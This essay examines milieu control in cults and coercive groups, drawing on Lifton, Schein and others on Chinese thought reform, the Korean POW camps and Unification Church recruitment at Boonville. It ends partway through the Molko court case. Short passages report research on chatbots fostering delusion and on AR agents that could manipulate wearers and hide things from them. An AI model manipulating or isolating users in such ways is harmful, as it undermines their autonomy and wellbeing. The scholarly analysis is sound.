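# Milieu control in cults and coercive groups: influence through a person's surroundings without a model of the person

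## What milieu control means and what it is compared with

Milieu control is the control of what a person hears, whom they meet and how their day runs, kept up long enough to change how they act or what they believe. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), his account of the Chinese Communist programme of political re-education through confession, group criticism and study. Others applied the term to religious sects. Lifton recalled in a later preface that by the 1980s, "deprogrammers" who tried to get people out of cults were using his chapter on the subject, and some cult leaders were studying it.

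Milieu control raises the general question of whether someone who controls a person's surroundings can reliably steer that person without being able to foresee how they will react. A leader can decide who sits beside a newcomer at dinner, what the newcomer reads and when the lights go out, yet have no idea what the newcomer thinks of any of it. If this kind of control is enough, influencing people depends less on understanding them than on having access to them.

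Psychiatrists have recently extended the comparison to chatbots. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, compare cases of delusion among heavy chatbot users with cults, coercive partners and the bond between guru and student. They see a common structure: closeness between two parties, unequal power, and fewer chances to check one's beliefs against other people's. They suggest this resemblance but have not measured it. A chatbot also controls far less of its user's day than a commune does, so the comparison depends on how strongly closeness and isolation can influence a person without that control.

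### Lifton's eight criteria

Lifton's book rests on interviews in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with forty people, Chinese and Western, who had gone through thought reform. Its twenty-second chapter sets out eight features for judging any environment. The first is milieu control, and he held that everything else depended on it. He defined it as the control of human communication, which includes what a person sees, hears, reads, writes and expresses, and in the end also the person's "communication with himself". Control of outside communication leads to control of this inner kind because someone who cannot compare what he hears with outside information, or think it over in peace, loses the means of testing it.

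George Orwell had imagined a machine, the two-way telescreen, exercising this kind of control. The Chinese version openly relied on people, who listened to one another and reported what they heard. Participants knew that the authorities heard a great deal, though they might not know who was telling what to whom. According to *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia entry on thought reform and related practices, such reporting means that members cannot safely voice doubts, so they never learn that their neighbours share them, and each takes the doubt for a personal failing. The entry's example is a large psychotherapy organisation whose leaders lost control of what members told each other. At a meeting of several hundred, clients spoke openly about their treatment for the first time, discovered how many agreed with them, and rebelled.

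Lifton wrote that milieu control "never succeeds in becoming absolute", because the people who carry it out let in outside information. He added that no milieu achieves complete totalism (his word for an all-or-nothing ideology combined with all-or-nothing personalities) and that totalism comes and goes within a movement.

His other seven criteria are these:

- Mystical manipulation: leaders provoke particular feelings and conduct in such a way that these seem to arise spontaneously, and they justify this by a higher purpose.
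- The demand for purity: the group divides everything into pure and impure and demands a perfection nobody can reach, which keeps members guilty and ashamed.
- The cult of confession: members must lay open their thoughts and their past, and sometimes own up to things they never did.
- The "sacred science": the doctrine passes for both holy and scientifically exact, so that doubting it is a sin and an error at once.
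- Loading the language: stock phrases bring thinking about hard questions to an early stop.
- Doctrine over person: where someone's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the experience has to give way.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist, usually in a figurative sense and occasionally in a literal one.

Some methods of thought reform need no knowledge of the individual, such as slogans, which are the same for everyone. But confession produces a file on each member, so thought reform is a less clean test of influence without prediction than it first appears.

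### Two disputed words

An American journalist, Edward Hunter, introduced "brainwashing" into English as a translation of a Chinese colloquialism, *hsi nao*, "wash brain". By 1961, Lifton thought the word was nearly useless because people had stretched it to cover almost anything Communists did. One American visitor returned from Moscow reporting that the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth. Worse, the word suggested an irresistible and magical method of total control. Lifton considered thought reform powerful, but not irresistible, magical or total. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied the same programme, preferred "coercive persuasion", meaning the persuasion of people who cannot leave the setting. Scholars and litigants later argued for years over whether anything of this kind explains membership in new religions.

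The word "cult" has a different problem because it implies disapproval. Many sociologists say "new religious movement" instead. According to Psychiatric Times, mental health professionals are more comfortable with "cult", perhaps because they see more of the people such groups have harmed. Lifton acknowledged in 1989 that the word had become somewhat pejorative, but he kept it for groups with a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes the object of worship, patterns of thought reform, and exploitation of members from above. This makes the disputed methods part of the definition. The narrower term "coercive group" means a group that restricts its members' information, contacts or exit, whether or not it is religious and whether or not the restrictions work.

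### Two routes of influence

One way to influence people is to model them. In this approach, called tailoring, the persuader learns what a person fears or wants, predicts how that person will respond to various messages, and picks the best one. The other way is to arrange the surroundings so that different people reach a similar outcome. For example, an airport can send every passenger through the duty-free shop without knowing who likes perfume.

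A single device could both tailor persuasion to its wearer and control what the wearer notices. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) warns of conversational agents in smart glasses that would use a wearer's profile, voice and pupil dilation to adjust their tactics in mid-conversation. It also warns of "virtual blinders" that would stop the wearer from noticing certain things. These are forecasts that no trial has tested, but they show how easily the two methods could be combined, since the system could choose the blinders to suit the wearer.

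Machine learning has a formal version of the distinction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, consider a platform whose predictions change the behaviour it is trying to predict, as when a recommended video gets more views because the platform recommended it. Write φ for the model now in use, θ for a new one, and D(φ) and D(θ) for how people behave under each. Let Risk be the average prediction error. The error of the new model once it is running, PR(θ), then splits into two parts:

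PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by people behaving differently once the new model is in place. A platform that makes this part negative has steered people towards behaviour it predicts better. A controller can therefore make people predictable without being able to predict them at the start.

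Steering people still takes some knowledge of them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Performative Power* that a firm has to run experiments or model how its users respond as a group, which it can do while knowing little about any one of them. In their simple market model, personalisation increases a firm's power to steer, while outside options reduce it, and competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce it to zero. The model concerns platforms and users who act rationally, so it proves nothing about communes. But it gives some reason to expect that isolation matters there, and that knowing the individual also helps.

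In thought reform, the people being controlled may even have done some of the predicting themselves. Lifton wrote that people who stop trusting the milieu but see no way out develop a "psychology of the pawn", in which they grow sensitive to cues and expert at anticipating the demands they will face next. Where the penalties are clear and steady, people inside the milieu can predict what is expected of them, so the controller has less need to predict their behavior.

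Psychologists long assumed, on inconclusive evidence, that people act more alike in strong situations, meaning those with clear expectations, real consequences and tight constraints. *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered meta-analysis of experiments in which 25,670 participants chose between cooperating and looking after themselves. Behaviour did vary less in strong situations than in weak ones. However, *Unlocking Personality*, Li's 2025 doctoral thesis, found that in experiments on paid dishonesty, strong situations could widen the differences between people when they also gave personality a way to affect behaviour. A temptation with a lot at stake may therefore make people act less alike. Economic games are also very different from months in a closed community, and they record what people do, which may not be what they believe.

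### Three readings of "without individual prediction"

The phrase "without individual prediction" can mean that the controller does not forecast what a person will do, has no information about them, or does not adjust to them. Evidence can fit one of these readings but not the others.

On the no-forecast reading, the controller may know a great deal about a person but cannot predict how that person will react to a particular message or event. Evidence from thought reform can support this reading at most, because the officials wanted what Lifton called "full observational control" and confession brought them more material every week. Even the absence of forecasts is uncertain there, because mystical manipulation aims at particular emotions and anyone attempting it must have some idea of what will produce them.

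Under the much stricter no-information reading, the controller knows nothing about the individual and gives everyone the same surroundings. Experiments can test this properly by randomly assigning people an identical change of surroundings, and mathematical models can assume it. Many recruiting groups put every newcomer through a standard programme, but such a programme can also draw on information about each person. According to *Extreme Influence*, recruiters for the Northern California branch of the Unification Church, the movement founded by Sun Myung Moon, took newcomers to an isolated rural site, watched them around the clock and kept them from talking to peers who might encourage doubts. They also ran exercises designed to bring out each person's emotional needs and vulnerabilities. If that description is right, the programme worked both through people's surroundings and through knowledge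 of them as individuals.

Hardly any real group fits the no-adjustment reading, in which the controller sets up the surroundings and then leaves them alone. Coercive groups work much like a thermostat, which keeps a room warm without a weather forecast by reacting to the current temperature. In the programmes that the encyclopedia entry covers, peers report expressions of doubt, approved conduct earns praise and small privileges, and someone who makes poor progress may go back through the humiliations of the early stage. Managers also ease off when a person seems close to breakdown. The group needs no foresight for this, because it responds to what the member has already done. Its success therefore cannot be credited to fixed surroundings alone, since these corrections may have produced most of it. The problem is greater with chatbots, because every reply depends on what the user has just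 written, even if nobody has tried to forecast that user's reactions. A test of no adjustment would have to give everyone the same scripted sequence.

### Compliance, conversion and retention

"Steering" must also be defined by its outcome, which can be compliance, conversion or retention. Compliance is doing what the controller asks, whatever one believes. Conversion is a change of belief or self-image that lasts when the pressure stops. Retention is staying in the group or the relationship over time. The sociologist James T. Richardson draws a similar distinction in the *Conversion* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, where "conversion" refers more to beliefs and "recruitment" to participation. People can take part for years without much belief, especially when leaving would mean losing their home and friends, and believers sometimes leave.

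Pressure can make people comply without doing much to change their views. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006) describes an early experiment of his in which seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays. Some were given strong instructions and promised an attractive reward for agreeing with the speaker, while others had a freer choice. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer group changed its attitudes more.

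Kelman then distinguished three processes by when the new behaviour appears. In compliance, it appears only while the influencer is watching. In what he called identification, a person accepts influence for the sake of a relationship, and the behaviour continues unwatched but fades when the relationship is out of mind. In internalisation, the new view fits the person's own values, and the behaviour depends on neither condition. He tested this on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. When the speaker could reward or punish the listeners, their attitudes changed only on a questionnaire that the speaker would supposedly see. When the speaker was attractive, the change appeared as long as the speaker was on their minds. When the speaker was credible, it appeared even if the speaker was neither going to see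 their answers nor on their minds.

Thought reform was one of the cases that led Kelman to add the middle category. He thought it went beyond outward conformity, but that the new beliefs still depended heavily on outside support. By the definition above, most such change is not conversion. *Extreme Influence* goes further and judges the programmes "abject failures" at changing beliefs for good, but says they did succeed in preparing people for long participation in the organisations that ran them. Whether milieu control is judged effective can therefore depend on whether one measures lasting belief or continued participation.

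### One chosen person, or some share of a crowd

"Reliably" also has two meanings. A method may work on whichever person the controller picks, or it may work on a steady share of a large number of people. Suppose a group invites 1,000 strangers to dinner. A hundred come, twenty of those spend a month at the group's farm, and sixteen are still there a year later. If each new thousand resembles the last and the guests decide independently, the group can expect between about eight and twenty-four new members from nearly every thousand. It can plan housing for them without knowing who they will be. But if it wanted one particular stranger, its chance of getting that person would be 1.6 per cent.

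The farm kept sixteen of its twenty guests, which makes it look far more powerful taken by itself, but all twenty had already accepted two invitations. The figure may reflect what the farm does to its guests, or it may reflect selection, in which a group ends up with committed members because everyone else has left. To tell which, one would have to send some of the other 980 people to the farm, or learn what the twenty would have done without it.

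A movement that needs members can survive by winning over a small, steady share of the people it reaches. A platform can also succeed by influencing a small share of its users, and the measure of power that Hardt and colleagues propose reflects this by averaging the change in behaviour over all participants. An interrogator or an abusive partner is trying to influence one particular person, so only success with that person counts.

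## Interviews with people who went through Chinese thought reform

In the early 1950s, officials in Chinese prisons tried to change the minds of foreign prisoners, most of whom had good reason to resist. According to Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960), the police had arrested several hundred European and American missionaries, businessmen and other professionals, probably to break up supposed spy rings, seize property or gain hostages. The police did not choose them for being easy to persuade. Several thousand United Nations soldiers went through a milder version of thought reform in prison camps in North Korea.

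### Whom the researchers interviewed

Lifton interviewed twenty-five Westerners and fifteen Chinese. The Chinese had all left for Hong Kong, so the sample leaves out anyone whom thought reform had persuaded to stay. Lifton acknowledged his psychoanalytic leanings in psychiatry and liberal leanings in politics, and he based his book on long life histories.

In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) drew on interviews with fifteen American civilians, conducted three to five years after their release from Chinese prisons. They looked for people who had experienced the full force of prison thought reform and had either given in or resisted. Such a sample can show how people changed but not how often, and they presented many of their conclusions as hypotheses.

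Schein had come to the subject as an Army psychologist. When the Korean War ended in 1953, the Army planned to interview every returning American prisoner, and it sent psychiatrists, psychologists and intelligence officers to meet them in Tokyo, in Inchon and on the ships home. The Air Force ran its own studies. *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (Biderman, 1957) reported on 235 returned airmen, about half of whom had faced attempts to get false confessions from them. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956) was written by Hinkle and Wolff, physicians advising the Department of Defense. They examined recently released prisoners, some for weeks, and also drew on information from the prisoners' families and former associates.

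All these people were recalling past events, often including conduct they had to justify. Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, observed that former prisoners grew vague and hesitant when pressed about discreditable acts, and were unaware of many of the causes of their own behaviour. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of what happened in the prisons than of why it worked.

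### A prison cell in Peking

Almost every case in which a Westerner came out praising his captors began in the Peking prison. According to Schein, prisoners there were usually arrested without being charged. The prisoner had to realize that he was guilty, that everyone except him could see his crime, and that his first task was to find out what it was. Officials judged guilt "objectively", so any act that might eventually have harmed the Chinese people counted as a crime, whatever the person had intended.

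The prison then barred him from sending or receiving mail, reading any newspapers except Communist ones, and forming close friendships except as part of his reform. Guards knew him by a number. A timetable fixed when he ate, washed and ran to the latrine, where he had about two minutes. He needed permission for almost anything else. Prisoners slept so close together that they had to turn over in unison at a signal. Hinkle and Wolff describe days of lectures, discussion and self-criticism that ran from morning until bedtime, with up to 56 hours of lectures a week.

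The prisoner shared a cell with about eight others who were further along in their own reform. They believed he was guilty and thought it their duty to help him see it, since he was holding back the whole cell. In "struggle" sessions they stood round him and shouted accusations for hours, and some cells beat their most stubborn members. A prisoner in manacles needed the same men to help him eat and relieve himself. The cell leader reported the prisoner's progress to the authorities and took their advice on how to handle him.

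The prisoner's cell mates would accept only a sincere confession, but nobody told him what to confess, and his early attempts brought more abuse. When he produced an acceptable confession, the interrogator often asked for a new one that went further. The cell mates also found real faults in the prisoners. They pointed out to priests that most missions employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys, and they accused a man who took up too much room in his sleep of bourgeois selfishness. Some prisoners came to recognise that they had looked down on the Chinese, and they felt guilty about it.

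Schein calls this part of the process "unfreezing". It wore down the prisoner's health, social support, self-image and values until he was ready to take any way out. The second part, "changing", began when he noticed that his cell mates trusted the government's promise of leniency and were sincerely trying to reform themselves. Once he saw them as people and no longer as agents of the prison, he felt guilty about his hostility towards them. He attached himself to one or more who seemed to have solved the problem he was stuck on, and learned from them to see himself from "the people's standpoint".

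He then went back over his own past. Innocent letters about a trip through farming country now looked like economic intelligence for the Americans, and chats with embassy staff about the mood of students looked like help for psychological warfare. The Peking officials wanted him to see things he had really done as crimes, not to invent a story. As he began to see them that way, his cell mates became warm and helpful and his loneliness ended. After perhaps half a dozen drafts of the confession, a court would usually sentence him to about the time he had already served and expel him from China.

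### Why several cell mates could replace a model of the prisoner

An interrogator working alone would have to judge which of a prisoner's excuses were hollow and what sort of person the prisoner might come to trust. Schein's account suggests that the group cell made much of this judgment unnecessary. Whatever defence the prisoner tried, at least one of several cell mates was likely to see through it because of his own personality. At least one was also likely to resemble the prisoner enough, in background or temperament, for the prisoner to identify with him. Nobody had to know in advance which cell mates these would be, so the group could influence the prisoner with less need for a model of him.

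The more cell mates a prisoner had, the more likely it was that at least one would see through an excuse. If each of eight cell mates had an independent one-in-five chance of seeing through it, the probability that all eight would miss it is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so at least one would catch it about 83 per cent of the time. The same calculation applies to finding someone to identify with. Real cell mates had been through the same training and would have tended to miss the same things, so each extra person would have added somewhat less.

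The cell mates' training also gave them general knowledge about prisoners. Hinkle and Wolff report that there were names for the usual ways prisoners avoided commitment, such as "finding a loophole", "spreading a smoke screen" and "window dressing". A cell mate who knew the list could apply it to a newcomer he had never met. Once the newcomer was trying to change, the others gave him examples to copy and told him at once whether he was changing in the right way. They also agreed with one another completely. Schein, citing Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, thought this pressure was almost impossible to resist.

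The prisoner did much of the work of fitting the confession to his own life. Nobody named his crime, so he had to search his memory for something that would meet the officials' standard, and he knew his past better than any interrogator did. The confession could therefore fit him closely without anyone having a theory of his character.

However, the officials knew a good deal about the prisoner. They had his autobiography and the cell leader's reports, and Hinkle and Wolff found that Chinese interrogators adjusted their manner to the type of man they thought they were dealing with. No one compared cells that held someone much like the prisoner with cells that did not. Schein's explanation is plausible, but it is based on what a small number of former prisoners remembered.

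### The camps in Korea

The Chinese held thousands of men in North Korea and mainly wanted propaganda from them. In the camps they broke groups up so that each man faced his captors alone, whereas in Peking a prisoner's cellmates joined forces against him.

Many prisoners expected torture or death and were surprised when Chinese soldiers shook their hands and congratulated them on their liberation. The captors said they regarded the men as misguided and would treat anyone willing to learn the truth well. The first winter was still terrible, and more than 40 per cent of the prisoners died within six months, from causes that included hunger, illness and cold. In the spring of 1951 the Chinese moved the survivors to permanent camps along the Yalu River, where food and shelter were much better.

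In the prisoner-of-war camps, the Chinese removed the officers, and later the sergeants and corporals, and put low-ranking or cooperative men in charge of squads. They usually found and removed any new leaders who emerged. They banned every activity they had not organised, including religious services. Informers reported on the men, and the Chinese let prisoners know that they had learned of even their most private conversations, so nobody could be sure of his best friend. An interrogator might show a man military information in a fellow prisoner's handwriting without mentioning that the other man had copied it from a manual.

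The captors passed on a letter from home only if it contained bad news or nothing of interest. When a man asked about his mail, they usually told him that none had come, which suggested that his family had abandoned him. They sent his own letters only if he put peace propaganda in them. Men who cooperated got extra food, fruit and cigarettes, and the camp newspapers gave food prizes for the most pro-Communist essays. Men classed as "progressive" wore a dove in the lapel and could move about and mix with others. Men who resisted lost food, medicine or privileges, and those who kept resisting were sent to special compounds for hard labour.

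The Chinese also made most of these prisoners write autobiographies, and interrogators traced every misfortune in them to the political system at home. This impressed drifters and men who had joined the Army because they had failed at everything else. The captors got poor results where their knowledge was poor, as when one lecturer told his audience that very few Americans owned cars. Prisoners turned group self-criticism into mockery, but seeing a man humiliate himself before his company over something like spitting in the wrong place still hurt morale.

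Schein (1963), in *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW*, explained that breaking up the groups mattered so much because contact with fellow prisoners was a powerful source of resistance, even if it was only glances or slang that the Chinese could not follow. A man who cannot talk to other prisoners also has a growing need to talk to someone, and the captor is available. With no fellow prisoners to ask, many men could not tell what counted as disloyal or how the Chinese would use what they signed.

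The American rule that a prisoner should give only his name, rank and serial number made prisoners easier to pressure, because nobody can live for years in a camp without discussing food or work. Once a man had broken the rule, his captors could tell him that his own side would treat him as a criminal, so he might as well keep breaking it. Since almost everyone had to break the rule, the Chinese could use this argument on almost any prisoner without knowing anything about his character.

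### Much compliance, little conversion

Researchers counted several different things, and the figures vary accordingly.

| Group | What researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American prisoners in Korea | One or more acts of collaboration | 10 to 70 per cent, depending on the criterion | Schein |
| American Army prisoners in Korea | Undue cooperation | 15 per cent | Farber and colleagues |
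| American Army prisoners in Korea | Falling short of the strictest standard of resistance | 95 per cent | Farber and colleagues |
| American aviators under interrogation about germ warfare | False confession | 38 of 78 | Hinkle and Wolff |
| American prisoners in Korea | Staying with the Communists after the war | 21 men | Farber and colleagues |
| German prisoners of the Soviet Union | Any sympathy for Communism | About 10 per cent | Hinkle and Wolff |

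Collaboration could mean anything from signing a peace petition to broadcasting praise of the Chinese Communists. Schein thought the collaboration percentages were meaningless as a verdict on the men, who often could not tell what counted as collaboration. The Chinese must have been pleased with the propaganda. They also ran the camps with few guards, although the camps' isolation and the hope of an armistice also discouraged escape. The programme did well at producing compliance, but Schein found virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war.

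It is doubtful that even the twenty-one who stayed were converted. Hinkle and Wolff concluded that few of them cared about Communism. Most had a reputation among their fellow prisoners as informers and expected to face charges at home, and the Chinese had promised them education and a better living. Some were disappointed and later returned to the United States. The captors had mainly retained these men rather than converted them, and they did so by making the return home look dangerous.

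Biderman objected to sorting men into those who confessed and those who resisted. He drew up a scale that ran from refusing all discussion to fully accepting one's guilt, with many steps in between, such as writing a confession but refusing to sign it, or filling it with obvious contradictions. Every airman who faced a long, intensive attempt to extract a confession ended up somewhere in the middle, and none became the "repentant criminal" the Chinese wanted.

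The civilian prisons produced some conversions. Schein estimated that perhaps no more than fifty Westerners went through the full Peking regimen. Most of the others were in inefficient prisons, or the authorities did not think them worth the trouble. Of the Americans who showed Communist influence on release, several soon wondered how they could have believed what they had said, and several others wavered between the two sides. A few others had changed for good and still held, years later, that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently.

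Hinkle and Wolff studied some of the people the press called "brain-washed" and found that they had similar backgrounds. Before their arrest, they had rebelled against their parents' way of life and had few ties at home. They spoke fluent Chinese, sympathised with the oppressed and had mostly been interested in socialism for years. After the revolution they had turned down the chance to leave China. Prison turned their sympathy into commitment, and they were openly pro-Communist for up to several months after their release. Most then went back to roughly the views they had held before.

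Schein agreed that real change needed both an effective group cell and an existing leaning. The officials did not have to know who had that leaning, because they could put many people through the same procedure and see who changed. But even in Peking they converted only some of the prisoners, and they could not choose which ones. They came much closer to being able to make any prisoner they chose comply. Hinkle and Wolff thought that nobody could hold out indefinitely in a group cell, and that everyone who came through one had confessed to something and taken part in the indoctrination.

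The changes usually faded once people got home. Released prisoners talked to friends, read back issues of magazines and compared what the Chinese had told them with what they now learned. Farber and colleagues added that attitudes such as loyalty depend on familiar cues, which the prison had removed and home restored. Both explanations fit Kelman's view that such beliefs depend on outside support.

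### Ordinary police methods

Hinkle and Wolff found no evidence that any psychologist, neurophysiologist or other scientist took part in the Chinese programme. One might expect psychologists to have been involved if the Chinese had known how to predict and manipulate individual minds. The Soviet police had refined methods that the Czar's secret police and other forces had used long before. The Chinese adopted much of this Soviet practice and developed their group methods by trial and error while recruiting peasants, students and captured soldiers during the civil war. Schein also concluded that the methods were not "diabolical, new, or irresistible".

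Biderman reached the same view from the airmen's interviews and reduced the methods of forcing compliance to eight:

- isolating the prisoner
- monopolising his attention
- exhausting him
- threatening him
- granting occasional favours
- showing that the captor controls everything
- degrading him
- enforcing trivial demands

A captor can do nearly everything on Biderman's list to a stranger. Biderman left out physical torture because he thought it neither necessary nor particularly effective. The airmen's worst ordeal was often an order to stand or sit at attention, in one case for a week with only brief breaks. The interrogators did not need to touch them, because each man was struggling against his own body. As long as he held the position, he was assuming that the interrogator could do something worse.

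Interrogators had to wear a prisoner down, but he also had to learn what to say. This was difficult because the interrogators refused to name the crime and seldom made their demands explicit. Each airman had to invent a detailed story that matched both the interrogators' beliefs about America and the stories other prisoners had invented. Some men failed to comply only because they could not work out what the Chinese wanted, and one attempt lasted two years. North Korean interrogators got false confessions faster by more direct means. The Chinese success rate tripled with experience, so skill made a difference even though nobody had a special science of the mind.

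Farber and colleagues tried to explain the results with the psychology of learning. They described the prisoner's condition as debility, dependency and dread: he was weak from hunger, tiredness and illness, relied on his captors for everything, and was constantly afraid. This misery produced confessions because the captor could relieve it. He could let the prisoner sleep or eat when the prisoner said something useful, and make things worse when he resisted. Occasional, unpredictable relief keeps hope alive and makes the rewarded behaviour very persistent.

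A captor working this way does not need to predict how a particular prisoner will respond. Farber and colleagues compared such captors to animal trainers, who can be very good at shaping behaviour without being psychologists. They believed that anyone in an extreme enough state of debility, dependency and dread would eventually comply to some degree, if he lived, but they thought nobody could yet say in advance which prisoners would resist best. Their account describes influence without individual prediction, although it is based on theory and laboratory results, not on a test with prisoners. The claim that anyone would eventually comply is also hard to refute, because one can always say of a man who held out that his condition was not extreme enough.

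### Chinese soldiers who said one thing and thought another

Thought reform was aimed mainly at Chinese people. *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959), a study for the United States Army, analysed 43 interviews with Chinese soldiers, most of them prisoners of war in Korea. The Chinese army had required these men to know the official doctrine, agree with it aloud and justify their daily conduct by it. They attended criticism meetings, and the army discouraged private friendships. One man reported that a comrade who cried out in his sleep was shot as a Nationalist spy after explaining that he had dreamt of a big cat biting him.

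Nearly all the soldiers conformed, and most did so from the start. One argued with his instructors about the working class, spent five days locked up alone and then decided to say whatever the instructors wanted. How well a soldier adapted had no relation to his loyalty. Soldiers who hated the regime often worked harder than others and were the first to shout the slogans, to avoid suspicion. One of them always smiled when officers came near, and would watch a new recruit for signs of laziness before he risked saying that the work was hard.

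The soldiers hardly minded reciting theories about history or economics, but they did mind having to confess to personal crimes, which left some of them anguished and wanting revenge. Few seem to have felt guilty about pretending. They said they had had no choice, and it did not occur to them that anyone might find this a poor excuse.

For compliance, these interviews support the idea of influence without prediction more directly than the Peking cases do. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi thought that army leaders would have struggled to tell true believers from men who were making the best of things. The army could therefore control what its soldiers said and did while misjudging what many of them thought. Soldiers also stayed in the ranks because they saw nowhere to run, though some deserted when they had a chance. Schein noticed a similar gap between behavior and belief in China as a whole. Visitors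 were struck by how alike everyone looked and spoke, but when Mao invited criticism in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, people responded with a burst of it.

Kirkpatrick and Uliassi acknowledged that their sample left out men who had resisted strongly, whom the Communists had probably executed or sent to labour camps, and complete believers, who would have died rather than be captured. They did not think this seriously affected their general findings. But it must affect the finding that nearly everyone conformed, because the missing resisters had not conformed. Soldiers who did not want to return to China also had a motive for telling Americans that they had only pretended to be Communists.

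### Hunger and fear

Most of the Western prisoners were hungry, cold, tired and frightened while their captors controlled what they heard and whom they met. This makes it hard to tell how much the control of communication, contacts and routine achieved by itself, though a few comparisons help.

Many Westerners in other Chinese prisons also suffered hardship but seldom changed their views. They were kept in solitary confinement, housed with unreformed prisoners they could not speak with, or put in study sessions that everyone treated as a ritual. This suggests that hardship alone did not convert people and that the group cell contributed. But the Peking prison also had more skilled and motivated staff, and the people who changed there had often been sympathetic to begin with, so the cell alone cannot explain the difference.

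Biderman found that attempts to extract a confession were especially likely to fail completely when interrogators used violence. Pain may stiffen resistance, but resistance may also have caused the violence, since Hinkle and Wolff report that interrogators often became brutal because a prisoner's resistance had exasperated them.

The Korean camps allow a comparison over time because food and shelter improved in 1951, while the captors continued to use informers, deliver mail selectively and remove leaders. But the men still remembered the first winter and knew that their captors were willing to let them die. The Chinese soldiers had not endured such a winter as prisoners, yet they complied more uniformly than the Americans, so starvation cannot have been essential to compliance. The Chinese soldiers also faced prison or execution if they spoke out, however. Everyone in these studies had lived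 under threat, and hardly anyone had been free to leave.

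## Field studies and counts of who joins a recruiting group

In the late 1970s, the Unification Church invited young people to its farm at Boonville, California, where they ate three meals a day, faced no threat of violence and were free to leave, at least in principle. This makes them a better test than prisoners of what control over company, information and routine can do without hunger or fear. A sociologist also followed guests at the church's workshops in Britain and counted how many joined, which was not possible in Chinese prisons.

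### Two recruits at Boonville

Two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal, sued the church, and their case reached the California Supreme Court. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, Mosk (1988) gave the court's account of how they joined. Because the case had not yet gone to trial, the law required him to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Molko and Leal. His account therefore largely follows theirs, although the church conceded for the purposes of argument that its members had knowingly misled them.

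In January 1979 Molko was 27, had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar examination and was visiting San Francisco, unsure what to do next. Two men at a bus stop told him they lived in an "international community" of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner that evening. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. At dinner, members kept him apart from the other guests and talked to him constantly. After a lecture on social problems, they showed slides of a farm in the country, invited everyone to visit it and told Molko a van was leaving in a few minutes. He said he had nothing with him and would rather think about it, but they promised to provide whatever he needed. He signed a form with his name, address and telephone number and left for the farm 15 minutes later.

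At the farm a member went everywhere with Molko, even to the bathroom in the morning. The day began with group exercises and breakfast, followed by a lecture on moral questions and a discussion in small groups. After lunch came more exercise, another lecture, another discussion and a break for a shower. The evening consisted of dinner, personal testimonials, singing and a last discussion, and Molko fell asleep exhausted. The lectures repeated every two days, so on Wednesday and Thursday he heard Monday's and Tuesday's lectures again, word for word.

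By the end of Tuesday Molko wanted to go back to San Francisco. The men who had recruited him said he was free to go and that a bus would leave at three in the morning, but they urged him to stay for the important information still to come, and he stayed. On Friday he asked again, and they persuaded him to spend the weekend at a second site, Camp K. On his twelfth day a member told him for the first time that the group belonged to the Unification Church. She explained that people who had heard bad stories about the church tended not to listen if they knew its name beforehand. Molko was confused and angry, but he agreed to stay and work out his confusion.

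He spent the next five to seven weeks in "advanced training" at Camp K. His parents flew in from Florida for a week and saw him for only a few hours, always with members present. He gave the church $6,000, became a formal member and studied for the California bar examination, which church leaders had told him would be the best way to help. As he left the last session of the examination, "deprogrammers" hired by his parents abducted him and took him to a motel. He left the church after three days with them.

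Leal, 19, was changing buses in San Francisco on her way to look at another university. A member told her she was waiting for a friend from Switzerland. When Leal said she loved to ski, the member said her friend was a skier too. Leal then got the same dinner, lecture, slides, form and farm as Molko had five months earlier. She had said at the start that she wanted nothing to do with a religious group. When she asked at the farm whether these people were "Moonies", the popular name for followers of Sun Myung Moon, a director said they were not. She learned the truth 22 days after meeting them. She too stayed, until deprogrammers seized her on a Los Angeles street where she was selling flowers for the church.

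Most of this programme required no knowledge of either recruit. The lecturers repeated a script, and two people with different backgrounds went through the same steps in the same order. The recruiters who accompanied guests could adapt to them. A constant companion can notice that a guest is restless and respond, as the recruiters did each time Molko asked to leave, and the remark about skiing was slightly tailored. The places where the church found Molko and Leal also helped it recruit them. Both were far from home and considering a change in their lives, and a recruiter at a bus station will meet many such people without having to find out who they are.

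It is hard to say how deeply either of them had changed. Beliefs built up over months gave way in three days, so they may have depended on the surroundings, as Kelman would have expected. But a motel room full of deprogrammers is also a controlled setting, and Molko's new opinions could have depended as much on that room as his old ones had on Camp K.

### What the court decided

Molko and Leal sued for fraud, deliberate infliction of emotional distress and false imprisonment. Molko also wanted his $6,000 back. Both admitted that they had known the church's name by the time they formally joined. They argued that the church had tricked them into a place where it could brainwash them, and that by the time it told them the truth they could no longer refuse.

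The church replied that they knew exactly whom they were joining when they joined, so the earlier lies no longer mattered. It described its methods as the kind of intensive religious practice found in many faiths. It also argued that no court could examine how a conversion came about without judging the religion, and the lower courts agreed.

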